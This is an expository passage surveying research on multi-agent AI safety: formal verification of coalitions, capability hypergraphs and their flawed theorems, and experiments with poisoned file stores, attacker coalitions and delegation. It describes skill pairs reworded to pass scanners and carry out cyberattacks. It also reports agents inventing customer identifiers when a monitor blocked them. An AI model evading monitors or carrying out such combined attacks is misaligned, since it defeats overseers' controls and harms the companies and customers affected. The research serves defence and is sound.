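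Namjoshi and Trefler show that several circular rules, though they never prove anything false, cannot prove every true property of a system. They give a circular rule that can, and show how to convert its proofs efficiently into non-circular proofs, so this kind of circular reasoning is convenient but not necessary.

### Splitting a group's goal among its members

The guarantees so far describe what agents will do. Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski (2023), in *Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability*, apply the same approach to what a coalition can force when each agent sees only part of the system. As the previous section explained, this question is undecidable for groups of agents with perfect memory, but decidable for a single agent. Their first rule therefore replaces one question about the group with one question about each member:

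- each member i has a strategy that achieves its own goal ψᵢ in a simplified environment Aᵢ
- the agents near i behave only in ways that Aᵢ allows
- therefore the coalition can achieve all the goals ψᵢ at once

An agent is "near" i if it is at most k links away, where two agents are linked if one reads a variable that the other controls. The rule is sound because the simplified environment allows everything the real neighbours can do, and possibly more, so a strategy that always succeeds in it also succeeds in the real system.

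The rule misses some abilities. In the paper's counterexample, two trains share a tunnel, and a controller sets a signal to "red", "train 1" or "train 2". A train can enter or leave the tunnel only when the signal shows its number. The controller may set the signal for any waiting train and returns it to red after that train has passed.

The two trains share the goal that each passes through the tunnel infinitely often. Together they can achieve it by taking turns. After leaving the tunnel, each train returns to the entrance only when the signal shows the other's number. But neither train can guarantee its own passages alone, because the controller may keep giving the signal to the other train, or the other train may stop in the tunnel and never come out. The shared goal therefore can't be split into separate goals that each train can achieve alone.

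A slightly different goal, that the signal shows each number infinitely often, can be split between the trains. Train 2 can guarantee that "train 1" keeps appearing by staying away until it does, and train 1 can do the same for "train 2". The original goal can't be split this way because a train's own conditions can mention the signal but not the other train's position.

Mikulski and colleagues' second rule divides the coalition into smaller groups and checks what each group can achieve. It can prove every ability of the coalition, but only because the division may be a single group containing everyone, in which case the company is checking the whole coalition again.

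The researchers tested both rules on robots that carry packages from a production line to a storage area. In the first experiment, the robots had to keep their energy above zero until at least one package arrived. The researchers guessed that robot 1 could deliver a package alone, so they split the goal into "robot 1 delivers" and "each robot keeps its energy above zero". The table gives the number of states and how long a depth-first search for a strategy took.

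| Robots, locations, initial energy | Whole system: states | Whole system: time | Split goal: states | Split goal: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2 | 8,170 | under 0.01 s | 1,356 | under 0.01 s |
| 2, 3, 3 | 110,000 | 0.02 s | 9,116 | under 0.01 s |
| 3, 2, 2 | 550,000 | timed out | 27,000 | under 0.01 s |
| 3, 3, 3 | out of memory | – | 440,000 | under 0.01 s |
| 4, 2, 2 | out of memory | – | 520,000 | timed out |

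Splitting the goal let the search handle roughly one more robot before it failed. It also helped a second method, which approximates the answer and is sometimes inconclusive. On the two smallest factories, this method gave no answer for the whole system but confirmed the ability once the goal was split. Mikulski and colleagues explain that the approximation works well for single agents and poorly for groups.

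In the second experiment, robots had to work in pairs, so the researchers used the second rule with each pair as a group. The whole-system check ran out of memory at four robots. The search by pairs took 0.36 seconds for six robots and timed out at eight. With only two robots, the pair is the whole coalition, and in one such factory both methods explored the same 3,409 states.

*Towards Assume-Guarantee Verification of Strategic Ability* (Mikulski, Jamroga and Kurpiewski, 2022) reports an earlier experiment with voters and a coercer who can punish them. With five voters, the whole system had 6.4 million states and checking it exceeded the two-hour limit, while the assume-guarantee check took 8 seconds with the approximate method. The assume-guarantee check took 135 seconds with six voters and timed out with seven. However, the test concerned what one voter could achieve, and *STV+AGR* (Kurpiewski,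 Mikulski and Jamroga, 2022), which uses the same test, notes that this made splitting the goal trivial. The savings therefore came entirely from simplifying the voter's environment. The paper's tool builds the simplified environment automatically, but users still have to find a way to split the goal.

These rules can show that a group can do something, but not that it cannot. Even if a theft does not split into goals that the members can achieve separately, they may still be able to commit it together, just as the trains can share the tunnel. To rule out the theft, a company needs a veto, an unconditional guarantee or a check of the whole coalition.

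Checking the whole system can take a great deal of computation. *Cooperative Concurrent Games* (Gutierrez, Kowara and colleagues, 2023) studies which properties hold when agents with their own goals can make binding agreements. It looks for arrangements in which no coalition can deviate in a way that guarantees it does better, however the others respond. The questions it considers range in difficulty from PSPACE to 3EXPTIME, a class in which the computing time can grow as an exponential of an exponential of an exponential.

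### Secrets that leak only in combination

Suppose a company wants to keep one bit secret, such as whether it will bid for a rival (1 for yes, 0 for no). Two agents share a random bit r, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The first agent publishes r. The second publishes the XOR of the secret and r, which is 0 if the two bits are equal and 1 if they differ.

| Secret | r | First agent publishes | Second agent publishes |
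|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each agent publishes 0 half the time and 1 half the time, whatever the secret is, so someone who sees only one message learns nothing about it. The two messages together reveal the secret, which is 0 if they are equal and 1 if they differ.

This does not contradict the proof that a system keeps all of its agents' unconditional guarantees, because secrecy is a requirement about a whole set of runs, not one that a single run can meet or break. We cannot tell from a log that contains only the published bits 0 and 1 whether an observer has learned anything. We have to compare the runs in which the secret is 0 with those in which it is 1. Computer scientists call this kind of requirement a *hyperproperty*.

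Testing larger groups may not help either. With ten agents, nine can each publish a random bit while the tenth publishes the XOR of the secret and those nine bits. Any nine of the messages together are completely random, but XORing all ten gives the secret.

The company can solve the problem by using a conditional guarantee that the second agent's message is safe as long as nobody publishes r or any information about it. If only the second agent and one other agent know r, the company can require the other agent never to send out anything that depends on r. The easiest way to enforce this is to give r only to agents that cannot communicate with outsiders.

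### From proofs to failure rates

For agents built on language models, the company will often have a measured failure rate instead of a proof. Suppose the requester submits a fake invoice in 4% of runs, and the approver would approve a fake invoice in 4% of runs. To work out how often a fake invoice gets approved, the company needs to know how often both agents fail in the same run.

The two rates do not determine the answer. Out of 100 runs, the requester might fail in runs 1 to 4 and the approver in runs 5 to 8, so that they never fail together. Or both might fail in runs 1 to 4. The general rule for any two failure rates p and q is:

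- the rate at which both fail is at least 0 and at least p + q − 1, and at most the smaller of p and q
- the rate at which at least one fails is p + q minus the rate at which both fail

| | Lowest possible | If failures are independent | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both fail | 0% | 0.16% | 4% |
| At least one fails | 4% | 7.84% | 8% |

Which row matters depends on the system. A fraudulent transfer needs both agents to fail, so the company wants failures that do not overlap. If they overlap completely, the second signature adds no protection. When any single error ruins the result, as when one agent researches a report and another writes it, overlapping failures are better because they spoil fewer reports.

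The range widens with more agents. If ten agents each fail in 4% of runs, at least one fails in between 4% and 40% of runs, or about 34% if the failures are independent. All ten fail in between 0% and 4% of runs.

These bounds apply only if the agents fail at the measured rates when they work together. An approver may fail in 4% of tests on ordinary invoices but almost always fail against a requester that has learned which invoices get through. A reliable bound therefore needs the statistical version of an unconditional guarantee, namely that each agent fails in at most 4% of runs whatever the other agents do. If both agents meet this standard, then by the same argument as before, at most 8% of runs include a failure by either agent.

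To get down to 0.16% without assuming independence, the company needs to know how the approver behaves in the runs where the requester has already failed. Suppose the approver approves at most 4% of fake invoices, whichever ones the requester chooses and whatever happened earlier. If the requester submits one fake invoice in at most 4% of runs and none in the rest, a fraudulent payment goes out in at most 0.16% of all runs. The limit of one invoice matters because a dishonest requester that submits 25 fake invoices, each with an independent 4% chance of approval, gets at least one approved about 64% of the time.

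## Formal models of combined capabilities in AI agents

A company that deploys AI agents usually has a list of each agent's tools and permissions, but rarely a table showing what happens for every combination of their moves. In 2026 several researchers proposed formal models that start from lists of tools and permissions. The models' basic result, that two agents that cannot cause a harm separately may be able to cause it together, is correct. But some of the further theorems are false, including ones that would have made the models more useful to companies.

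### Capabilities and rules

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) describes an AI system as a set of capabilities and a set of rules for combining them. A capability is something the system can do, such as searching a database or booking a flight. A rule has preconditions and results, and whoever has all the preconditions also gets the results. Spera calls such a system a *capability hypergraph*. A hypergraph is like an ordinary graph, except that an arrow can start from several points at once instead of just one.

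The *closure* of a set of capabilities A, or cl(A) for short, is everything that A leads to:

1. Start with the capabilities in A.
2. Find every rule whose preconditions are all in the set, and add its results.
3. Repeat step 2 until it adds nothing new.

Suppose a company's payment system has two rules:

| Preconditions | Result |
|---|---|
| edit supplier records, write invoices | pass off a fake invoice |
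| pass off a fake invoice, approve payments | make a fraudulent payment |

If a group of agents can edit supplier records, write invoices and approve payments, the first round adds a fake invoice and the second adds a fraudulent payment.

The computation is fast because a program can count each rule's missing preconditions and apply the rule when the count reaches zero. With n capabilities and m rules that have at most k preconditions each, the running time grows in proportion to n + mk.

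The company decides which capabilities are forbidden. A set of capabilities is *safe* if its closure contains none of them.

### Two safe agents that are unsafe together

Spera's main theorem is that combining two safe sets of capabilities can give an unsafe one. The proof needs only three capabilities, and we can use "request", "approve" and "transfer" from the transfer example. "Transfer" is forbidden, and the only rule is that "request" and "approve" together produce it.

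- cl({request}) = {request}, so the requester is safe.
- cl({approve}) = {approve}, so the approver is safe.
- cl({request, approve}) = {request, approve, transfer}, so the pair is unsafe.

No smaller example exists, because each agent needs an allowed capability that the other lacks, and the harmful capability is a third. The example also needs a rule with two preconditions. If every rule had only one precondition, we could trace any capability in the pair's closure back to a single starting capability, and the agent with that starting capability could cause the harm alone.

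Pauly used the same layout in 2001 to prove that what individuals can do alone does not determine what they can do as a group. Spera presents the theorem as the first formal proof of its kind for AI capabilities, but acknowledges that logicians and security researchers already knew of the phenomenon.

Spera concludes that a system whose builders check each component separately "has no formal guarantee of system-level safety". This is true if the builders rely on checks of what each component is unable to do, but not if they have an unconditional guarantee, such as that the approver always declines.

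### Which groups are unsafe

A *minimal unsafe set* is an unsafe set that becomes safe if we remove any one of its members. The payment system with two rules has three:

- {edit supplier records, write invoices, approve payments}
- {pass off a fake invoice, approve payments}
- {make a fraudulent payment}

Spera's coalition criterion is that a group of agents is unsafe exactly when its combined capabilities contain a minimal unsafe set. Every unsafe group contains such a set, because removing capabilities one at a time for as long as the rest stays unsafe eventually leaves a minimal unsafe set. Conversely, any group that contains a minimal unsafe set is unsafe, because adding capabilities never shrinks the closure, so the group can reach everything that the set leads to.

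Suppose three agents each have one of the capabilities in the first set. Every agent and every pair is safe, but the three together are unsafe.

Spera recommends listing all minimal unsafe sets in advance and comparing each new group with the list. But to check one group, the company only needs to compute the closure of the group's combined capabilities.

The list is more useful for designing a per-agent check that also covers every group. The company can pick one capability from each minimal unsafe set and withhold it from all agents. Then no group of any size has a complete minimal unsafe set. In this example, withholding "approve payments" and "make a fraudulent payment" is enough, but a person then has to approve the genuine payments.

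### What the model leaves out

In this model, agents never lose capabilities and nobody opposes the group, so the group ends up with the same closure whatever order its members act in, even if they all act at once. The model describes what all the agents could bring about if they cooperated, not what some of them could force against the rest.

In a capability hypergraph, adding a capability never removes another, so the treasurer's veto, which limits every other group in the game model, has no effect. The hypergraph also does not account for shared resources, so the two purchasing agents that share a $1,000 budget would both get their $700 purchases.

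These omissions make groups look more powerful than they are, which can cause false alarms but not missed harms. Because a missing rule does lead to missed harms, the company has to list every capability of every agent and every way of combining them, which is hard when an agent can write and run its own code.

### How common the rules are

Spera also measured how often ordinary tasks involve steps with several preconditions. Of 900 records of multi-tool tasks from two public benchmarks, 42.6% included such steps (95% confidence interval: 39.4% to 45.8%). The rate was 47.4% for ToolBench G3 and 36.5% for TaskBench.

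Most such steps are harmless, like an itinerary that needs both a flight and a hotel booking, so their frequency does not measure danger. The study shows only that the kind of rule behind the theorem is common. It did not define any forbidden capabilities or combine the capabilities of separate agents.

For ToolBench, an automated rule identified the dependencies, and two people labelled a tenth of the records by hand. The two agreed well with each other, but Spera acknowledges that the rule may still overcount or undercount dependencies. Spera describes the study as covering four benchmarks but lists the results for two as pending.

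A second test compared planning methods. A standard workflow planner started steps before all their preconditions were ready in 38.2% of cases. Spera's planner never did, because by definition it waits for every precondition. The 38.2% comes from a subset of 280 ToolBench records, though the first test found such dependencies in only about 237 ToolBench records. The paper does not explain the mismatch.

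Spera works at the company Minerva CQ, and according to a note on the paper's first page, a provisional patent covers the methods. Spera therefore has a commercial interest in their adoption.

### Which of the other theorems hold

The paper's closure algorithm, main theorem and coalition criterion are correct, but four of its other results are incorrect. The result numbers below come from the version in which the main theorem is Theorem 9.2. Another version probably exists, because the follow-up paper, *Capability Safety as Datalog* (Spera, 2026), cites the same results under different numbers.

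According to Theorem 8.4, capabilities have diminishing returns, meaning that a new capability adds at most as much to a larger set as to a smaller one. The transfer example contradicts this. Starting from nothing, "request" and "approve" each add one capability, but together they add three, so "approve" adds two when "request" is already present.

The theorem in fact fails whenever combining sets produces something new. Let X and Y be sets that equal their own closures. Their overlap also equals its own closure, because any rule with its preconditions in both sets has its results in both. Diminishing returns would then require:

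- |cl(X ∪ Y)| ≤ |X| + |Y| − |X ∩ Y|

The right-hand side is the number of capabilities that X and Y already contain between them, so combining the two sets could not add any. The theorem therefore holds only in systems where the paper's main theorem does not apply.

Corollary 8.5 of the paper shows that the *greedy* method, which always picks the capability with the largest immediate gain, achieves at least 63% of the best possible total. This guarantee does not hold without diminishing returns. Suppose two capabilities unlock nothing separately but together unlock 98 others, and two different capabilities each unlock one other. With two picks, the greedy method takes the second pair and gains 4 capabilities, while the best choice gains 100. A company that used this method to estimate how far an agent could get with two extra permissions could greatly underestimate it.

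**Recognising a minimal unsafe set.** Theorem 9.4 states that deciding whether a given set B is minimal unsafe is coNP-complete. Problems in coNP are those for which a computer can quickly check a proof that the answer is "no". But there is a quick method:

1. Compute the closure of B and check that it contains something forbidden.
2. Remove each member of B in turn, and check that the closure of the rest contains nothing forbidden.

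Removing one member at a time is enough, because every smaller subset lies inside one of the sets from step 2. A set of ten capabilities therefore takes eleven closures. The problem can be coNP-complete only if P equals NP, meaning that computers can quickly solve every problem whose solutions they can quickly check. Most computer scientists believe that P does not equal NP. Spera repeats the error in the follow-up.

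Some related problems are computationally hard. One is listing every minimal unsafe set of capabilities. If a harm takes 20 steps and either of two capabilities is enough for each step, there are more than a million such sets. Finding the smallest group of agents that can cause a harm is also hard in general, because it includes the set cover problem, a standard hard problem that asks for the fewest sets that together contain every required item.

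**Detecting new capabilities.** Spera calls a capability emergent if a set reaches it only with the help of a rule that has several preconditions. Deciding whether a set has any emergent capability is little more than finding paths in a graph, which parallel computers do quickly. We first follow only the rules with one precondition, then look for a rule with several preconditions, all of which we have reached, and a result we have not. If there is no such rule, the set has no emergent capability. Spera's Theorem 8.3 instead states that the problem is P-complete, which would mean that parallel computers probably cannot speed it up much.

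The paper's proof encodes a logic circuit as a hypergraph and checks for an emergent capability only at the circuit's output, but capabilities inside the circuit can be emergent even if the output is not. The encoding does work for determining whether a particular capability is in the closure, which is what a company worried about a specific harm needs to know.

According to Lemma 10.1, every new capability that an agent can safely acquire is the only missing precondition of some rule. A capability that appears in no rule is a counterexample. If the requester gets a translation tool that no rule mentions, the requester stays safe, but the tool is not a missing precondition of any rule.

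A second kind of counterexample matters more for safety. Suppose an agent can only approve payments. "Edit supplier records" is not on its list, because the rule for fake invoices also requires "write invoices". The agent remains safe if it acquires "edit supplier records", but it then needs only "write invoices" to make a fraudulent payment.

The paper uses the lemma to prove that its "safe audit surface" is a complete guide to what an agent can safely acquire, so this proof also fails. The audit surface also includes the capabilities with the largest immediate gains, but these need not include the missing ones. A company can instead compute the closure once for each candidate capability, with that capability added.

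### Skills that are harmful in combination

In a capability hypergraph, a harm depends only on which capabilities are present. *Runaway Reaction* (Zhou, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also accounts for the order in which they are used. It studies agent skills, which are packages of instructions and scripts that an agent can load for a type of task, often from a public marketplace. For example, an agent can leak a password by reading a password file and then sending a message, but not by sending the message first.

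They define what a skill can do as all the ordered arrangements of its capabilities, without repeats. A skill with capabilities a and b has four: a, b, a then b, and b then a. Two skills with two different capabilities each have 8 arrangements apart. Together, they have four capabilities and 64 arrangements:

| Capabilities used | Arrangements |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| 3 | 4 × 3 × 2 = 24 |
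| 4 | 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 24 |

Checking the skills separately covers 8 of the 64 possible arrangements of their capabilities. If each skill had three capabilities, the two skills would have 30 arrangements separately and 1,956 together. If order didn't matter, two skills with two capabilities each would have 6 combinations separately and 15 together.

The paper proves three theorems about this:

1. If every arrangement of the combined skills is safe, each skill is safe alone.
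2. If both skills are safe alone, any unsafe arrangement must be among the new ones.
3. A check that looks at each skill separately therefore never sees the unsafe arrangements.

All three follow almost directly from the definition. They show where any harm must be, but not how likely it is, and all 56 new arrangements may be harmless. As in Spera's model, adding a skill never removes a danger, so the definition cannot represent a skill that asks a person to confirm before anything leaves the computer.

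To test whether such harms occur in practice, Zhou and colleagues selected 560 pairs of public skills that complemented each other for one of eight kinds of cyberattack. Checked individually, about 98% of the skills passed each of three security scanners. When an agent loaded an unmodified pair in a sandbox, it carried out the attack in a minority of cases, but several times as often as with random pairs. After the researchers adjusted the wording of the skills, the attacks succeeded much more often, and more than 90% of the skills still passed the scanners. The results varied a lot between language models, and hints in the user's request made attacks more likely.

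These results show that passing a scanner is weak evidence about what skills do together. They show less clearly how much of the harm requires both skills, because the main comparisons are between different pairs, and even random pairs sometimes led to an attack. Measuring this would require running each skill alone with the same requests. For requests without hints, the paper's text describes attack success with adjusted skills as low, but a table shows attacks succeeding for more than half of the selected pairs.

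A company that accepts the result has to test skills in the combinations its agents will load. The researchers' collection of 4,000 skills has almost 8 million pairs, which is too many to test. An agent limited to ten approved skills has only 45 pairs, but some harms may require three skills together, and testing pairs would miss them.

### Contracts for a language-model agent

The models so far describe what agents could do. Bensalem, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required*, propose contracts about what an agent will do, with a probability attached to each. Their example is a care-home robot that has to visit three residents and bring them water if needed. Three layers check it at different times:

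| Layer | When it checks | What it guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| User | before the robot observes its surroundings | the plan fits the request and the rules |
| Operational | after it observes them | conditions are ones the robot is certified for |
| Functional | while it moves | no collisions or excessive force |

Each layer assumes what the layer before it guarantees, as in the assume-guarantee rules of the previous section. For example, the operational layer blocks visits to a room where a clinical procedure is under way, but it assumes that the user layer has already removed rooms where the caregiver is not allowed to send the robot.

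Suppose that the user, operational and functional layers keep their guarantees in 95%, 90% and 92% of runs, respectively. From these rates alone, the company can conclude only that all three do so in at least 77% of runs (95 + 90 + 92 − 200). Suppose it also knows that the operational layer keeps its guarantees in 94% of the runs where the user layer does, and that the functional layer does so in 96% of the runs where both of the others do. Then all three keep their guarantees in 0.95 × 0.94 × 0.96, or about 85.7%, of runs.

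The paper also gives a bound that uses how often each pair of layers fails together, but it presents this bound as a minimum when it is a maximum. If each of the three pairs fails together in 2% of runs, the formula adds 6 points to the 77% and gives 83%, while the paper's own exact calculation from the same overlaps gives 82.6%. When all three layers fail in a run, the 77% figure subtracts that run three times and the correction adds it back three times, so the run no longer counts as a failure. Adding the overlaps for only two of the three pairs avoids this and gives a valid minimum of 81%.

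The two figures that the paper calls exact, 82.6% and 85.7%, are also inconsistent with each other. The success rates behind the second figure imply that the user and operational layers fail together in 4.3% of runs, not 2%. Bensalem and colleagues describe the numbers as illustrative, so the inconsistency does not undermine the approach, but a company could not use the numbers as a certificate.

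The claim that three layers are "structurally required" rests on when information becomes available. The robot cannot know whether a corridor is blocked until it looks, or whether it will collide until it moves. In the proof, a single component that performs all three checks in sequence counts as three layers. The theorem is therefore about how many stages of checking are needed, and it does not determine how many separate programs a company needs.

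To use these contracts, a company has to measure each layer's success rate and repeat the measurement on new runs whenever it changes the language model. Standard statistical methods do not apply directly, because each step of a run depends on the earlier ones. If several layers use the same model, one weakness can make them all fail at once.

The framework covers only a single agent. Bensalem and colleagues leave groups as an open problem because the user layer checks a person's request but not messages from other agents. They suggest adding a layer to trace every instruction back to an authorised person. In the payment example, the approver would have to confirm that a person had asked for the payment before acting on the requester's message.

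### What a survey of verification methods found

*Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026) surveys 38 studies on specifying, verifying and enforcing the safety of language-model agents, and also lists groups of agents as an open problem. According to the survey, checks on single agents cannot capture collusion, failures that spread from agent to agent, or misplaced trust between agents. It proposes contracts between agents as a research direction, not as a method companies can already use.

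Only two of the 38 studies verify multi-agent systems, and both model the group as one combined machine. Of the seven safety tools that the survey compares, only AgentProof addresses interactions between agents, and only in part. AgentProof checks the map of a workflow before the system runs, much like the backward calculation for turn-based systems. In a test on 18 workflows, it found structural defects in 27% and violations of a rule requiring human approval in 55%. It handles maps with up to 5,000 points in under a second. However, it needs a complete map in advance, and many agents decide their next steps as they go.

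A contract between agents must also express what the company means. On one benchmark, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, translated plain-language planning tasks into a formal language. The grammar was valid in 96.1% of cases, but the meaning was right in only 24.8%. The best specially trained model reached 34.2%. These models are now old, but even a better translation would be hard to check in a new field because, as Dantas and colleagues point out, there is no correct version to compare it with. If the company's rule about genuine invoices is mistranslated, even a flawless proof will verify the wrong rule.

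The survey is incomplete. One person selected the studies, and three of the survey's authors later checked the selection and found 11 relevant studies missing. The authors rate the certainty of the evidence as very low for seven of their nine main claims.

One of those seven comes from a study of two small language models handling customer transactions. A monitor blocked up to 94% of unsafe actions, but in most settings the agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. When the monitor blocked one route, the agents tried others, such as inventing customer identifiers. Dantas and colleagues therefore advise companies to measure how many whole tasks agents complete both safely and correctly, as well as how many unsafe actions a monitor blocks. For the payment system, this means counting how many genuine invoices the requester and the approver pay without also paying a fake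 one.

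## Controlled experiments on groups of language-model agents

To show that a failure comes from the group, an experiment must also test the members separately. Few experiments on language-model agents do this. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, including 44 that mainly evaluate it. Of those 44, 21 studied failures that a single agent could also have, but only six ran a single agent for comparison. The other 15 can't show whether a single agent would have failed just as often.

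*Auditing Agent Harness Safety* (2026) is one of the six. Its single-agent version has the same kind of goal, tools, access rules and hidden checkpoints as the group version, and the same automatic checker scores both. Only the group version is scored for leaks between agents.

Some failures, such as collusion, require several agents by definition. To study them, researchers can keep the group and change one relation within it, for example by removing a communication channel. Yang and colleagues found such a comparison in 12 of the 36 works that needed one.

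The failures in the experiments below are of three kinds:

| Kind of failure | Example with the transfer | Do the theorems predict it? |
|---|---|---|
| Joint ability: agents can do something together that none of them can do alone | The requester and the approver pay a fake invoice | Yes, because what each agent can do alone does not determine what a group can do |
| Broken assumption: an agent is safe only if another agent does its part, and the other agent fails to | The approver trusts the requester to attach genuine invoices | Yes, because a conditional guarantee lapses when its condition fails |
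| Changed behaviour: an agent acts differently because of the agents around it | The approver stops checking after seeing others approve everything | No, though they imply that a test in one kind of company is not an unconditional guarantee |

### Harms that take several agents

An observer can sometimes combine several agents' answers to learn a secret that no single answer contains, as in the XOR example. Patil, Stengel-Eskin and Bansal (2025) tested this in *The Sum Leaks More Than Its Parts*, using 119 scenarios in which each agent holds one table of data. In one scenario, separate agents hold customers' names, purchases and insurance claims. Their combined answers reveal that John, who has no diagnosed heart condition, is monitoring himself for one. No single table is enough to infer the secret, so the single-agent baseline is zero by design.

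The attacking agent, which ran on Qwen3-32B, received a correct plan for what to ask, so the results approximate the most information that could leak. The researchers varied the model behind the defending agents (Qwen3-32B, Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5) and the way those agents decided whether to answer. They also included harmless tasks that need several agents' answers, to measure how much each defence interferes with legitimate work.

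| How the defending agents decide | Sensitive questions blocked | Harmless tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| Each reasons step by step | 31–39% (Qwen and Gemini) | 64–76% |
| Each also considers what the asker may be trying to find out | 89–97% | 53–62% |
| They share their records of past questions, and any one of them can block an answer | 86–90% | 66–70% |

Sharing records gave the best balance, so here the defenders did better as a group than when they decided separately. An agent that sees all the questions can notice a dangerous combination that would look harmless to agents who each see only some of them.

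Yang and colleagues also point to a study in which Arif, Lou and Zheng split a harmful instruction into fragments and tested them one at a time and then together, which isolates the effect of combining them.

Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?*, built tasks similar to the transfer example. An agent receives a message, for instance that a $100 expense has been approved, and decides whether to request the payment. It cannot see whether the message is true. The payment tool then checks the approval signatures. This setup separates the powers to deliver a message, sign an approval and trigger a payment.

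Suppose signers cannot forge or share signatures, and honest signers never sign false claims. The smallest coalition an attacker must control to force a valid approval of a false claim is then one signer if the rule requires one signature, and two if it requires two. That coalition cannot force a payment, because the agent that receives the approval may decline to request the payment.

In a study of 7,440 calls to two models, Claude Sonnet 5 never requested payment on a false claim when the attacker controlled too few signers to satisfy the signature rule. When the attacker controlled just enough, it requested payment in 40% of cases under a one-signature rule and 33% under a rule requiring two particular signers. It also acted on only 0.8% of true claims under a rule accepting any two of three signatures.

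A separate test used 80 tasks and 960 calls to Llama 4 Maverick. The rate of false payments was 0% when too few signers were compromised to satisfy the signature rule and 100% when enough were. However, the researchers included only models that had behaved as expected in a pilot, and only Llama passed. The result therefore mainly confirms that the signature rule works as designed.

Another study, with 48 tasks and 2,688 initial calls, compared what agents requested with what the payment tool did when the approval was invalid:

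| Model | Agent requested payment | Tool paid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.8% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0% | 0% |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 52.1% | 0% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 54.2% | 0% |

The zeros in the last column occur because the tool is designed to reject every invalid approval. Nemotron and Llama would have failed a test of behaviour alone, although neither could move any money this way. But the tool checks only signatures, so it accepts a false claim if enough compromised signers approve it.

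### When one agent relies on another's report

Companies can save money by having a strong model delegate work to weaker, cheaper ones. In *Only as Safe as the Weakest Agent*, Wang and Mannby (2026) tested how this affects safety in two widely used coding tools, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, and in a small program of their own.

In each trial, the system answers a question about a short fictional story, choosing between two possible answers. The correct answer is in a store of files, where the researchers have also planted false records. A trial counts as a failure if the system answers correctly without the false records but incorrectly with them.

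In Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 either reads the files itself or delegates the reading to the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. In Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol does the same with GPT-5.6 Terra. All conditions use the same 180 facts, and the researchers' own program has more runs because it pools several pairs of models. The table shows the number of failures in the four tests where the contrast is clearest:

| System and type of false record | Strong model reads | Weaker model works alone | Strong model delegates to weaker one | Strong model delegates to equally strong one |
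|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, one false note | 1 of 180 | 22 of 180 | 20 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Claude Code, several false files | 1 of 180 | 136 of 180 | 75 of 180 | 0 of 180 |
| Codex, one false note | 0 of 180 | 58 of 180 | 44 of 180 | 1 of 180 |
| Researchers' program, repeated false claim | 0 of 540 | not measured | 553 of 900 | 11 of 540 |

Delegation alone did not cause the failures. When the store contained no false records, delegating to the weaker model produced no failures in either product. Groups of equally strong models also did about as well as a strong model alone.

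The strong model is reliable assuming the report it receives is reliable, but the weaker model's report often was not. Testing only the strong model would have missed the problem, but testing each model separately would have revealed it, because the weaker one also failed when tested alone.

The paper's title fits some of these results better than others. The pair failed nearly as often as the weaker model alone when there was one false note, but only about half as often when there were several false files. The weaker model's results also did not reliably predict which questions the pair would get wrong. In the test with several false files, Haiku alone failed on 136 facts, and the pair failed on 57 of those, almost exactly the number expected by chance. The pair also failed on 18 facts that Haiku alone had answered correctly.

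Wang and Mannby ran seven other combinations of system and false record. In four, delegation increased failures, but the strong model already failed fairly often alone. In the other three, delegation made no clear difference. In two of these, the false records had no warning signs and fooled the strong model almost every time. In the third, there were no failures with or without delegation. Delegation therefore increased failures most when the false records were good enough to fool the weaker model but not the strong one.

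Part of the explanation may be that reports leave out warning signs. When Opus read the several false files itself, it noted in all 180 trials that their origin was missing. Haiku's reports mentioned this in only 96 trials. The pair failed in 21 of those 96 trials, and in 54 of the 84 where the report didn't mention it. But with the single false note, mentioning the problem made no clear difference to how often the pair failed.

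The comparison changed the reader's instructions as well as the reader. In the two products, the strong model wrote its own instructions for the weaker one, so the weaker model had to summarise the files rather than choose between two answers. The researchers could keep the instructions the same only in their own program.

A simulated chain of agents shows how much access to the source matters. An attacker tries to mislead a worker, which then reports to a third agent. Wang and Mannby tested five models in the last position, with 150 to 180 questions each:

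| What the last agent receives | Wrong answers |
|---|---|
| Report from a worker that nobody attacked | 0 of 780 |
| Report from an attacked worker | 95–98%, depending on the model |
| Report from an attacked worker, plus the source | 0 of 780 |

When the last agent had the source, it no longer had to rely on the worker. Two simpler precautions also helped in one of the real coding tools. Requiring the weaker model to quote the original record reduced failures from 15 of 40 to 3 of 40. Adding a checker that knew only that the store might be unreliable reduced them to 1 of 40. The difference between these two results is too small to tell which precaution is better.

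Whether an agent accepts false information also depends on how it is presented. Wang and Mannby delivered the same false text either as the result of delegated work or as a message from a fellow agent. The receiving agent adopted it in 102 of 120 trials when it came as delegated work and in 18 of 39 when it came as a message. Across 18 models, those that best resisted a fellow agent's unsupported claim tended to be the most vulnerable to a forged document. An agent that passes a test with one kind of input may therefore fail with another.

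This seems to conflict with a result from Zhu and colleagues, who sent identical final messages along different routes. In 12,480 calls to four models on 120 tasks, none of their 27 comparisons met their standard for a large effect, a change of at least 10 percentage points that chance could not easily explain. But the receiving agent in their study could not see the route, whereas in Wang and Mannby's test it could see who the message came from.

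When Zhu and colleagues let the agents along the route rewrite the message, the route had a larger effect, but the direction of the effect was inconsistent. In one setting, switching routes lowered the rate of false payments by 33 points for GPT-5.4 and 17 for Claude, raised it by 7 for Llama, and left it unchanged for Nemotron. The changed wording may explain these effects, since the message now varied with the route.

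### Dividing up a harmful task

In Wang and Mannby's tests, delegation did little harm if both agents were equally strong. *The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (2026) tested agents that operate computers, using ordinary-looking instructions that can lead to harm. There, models caused harm more often inside multi-agent frameworks than alone. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 both planned the work and operated the computer in one framework, harm occurred in roughly 88% to 93% of cases.

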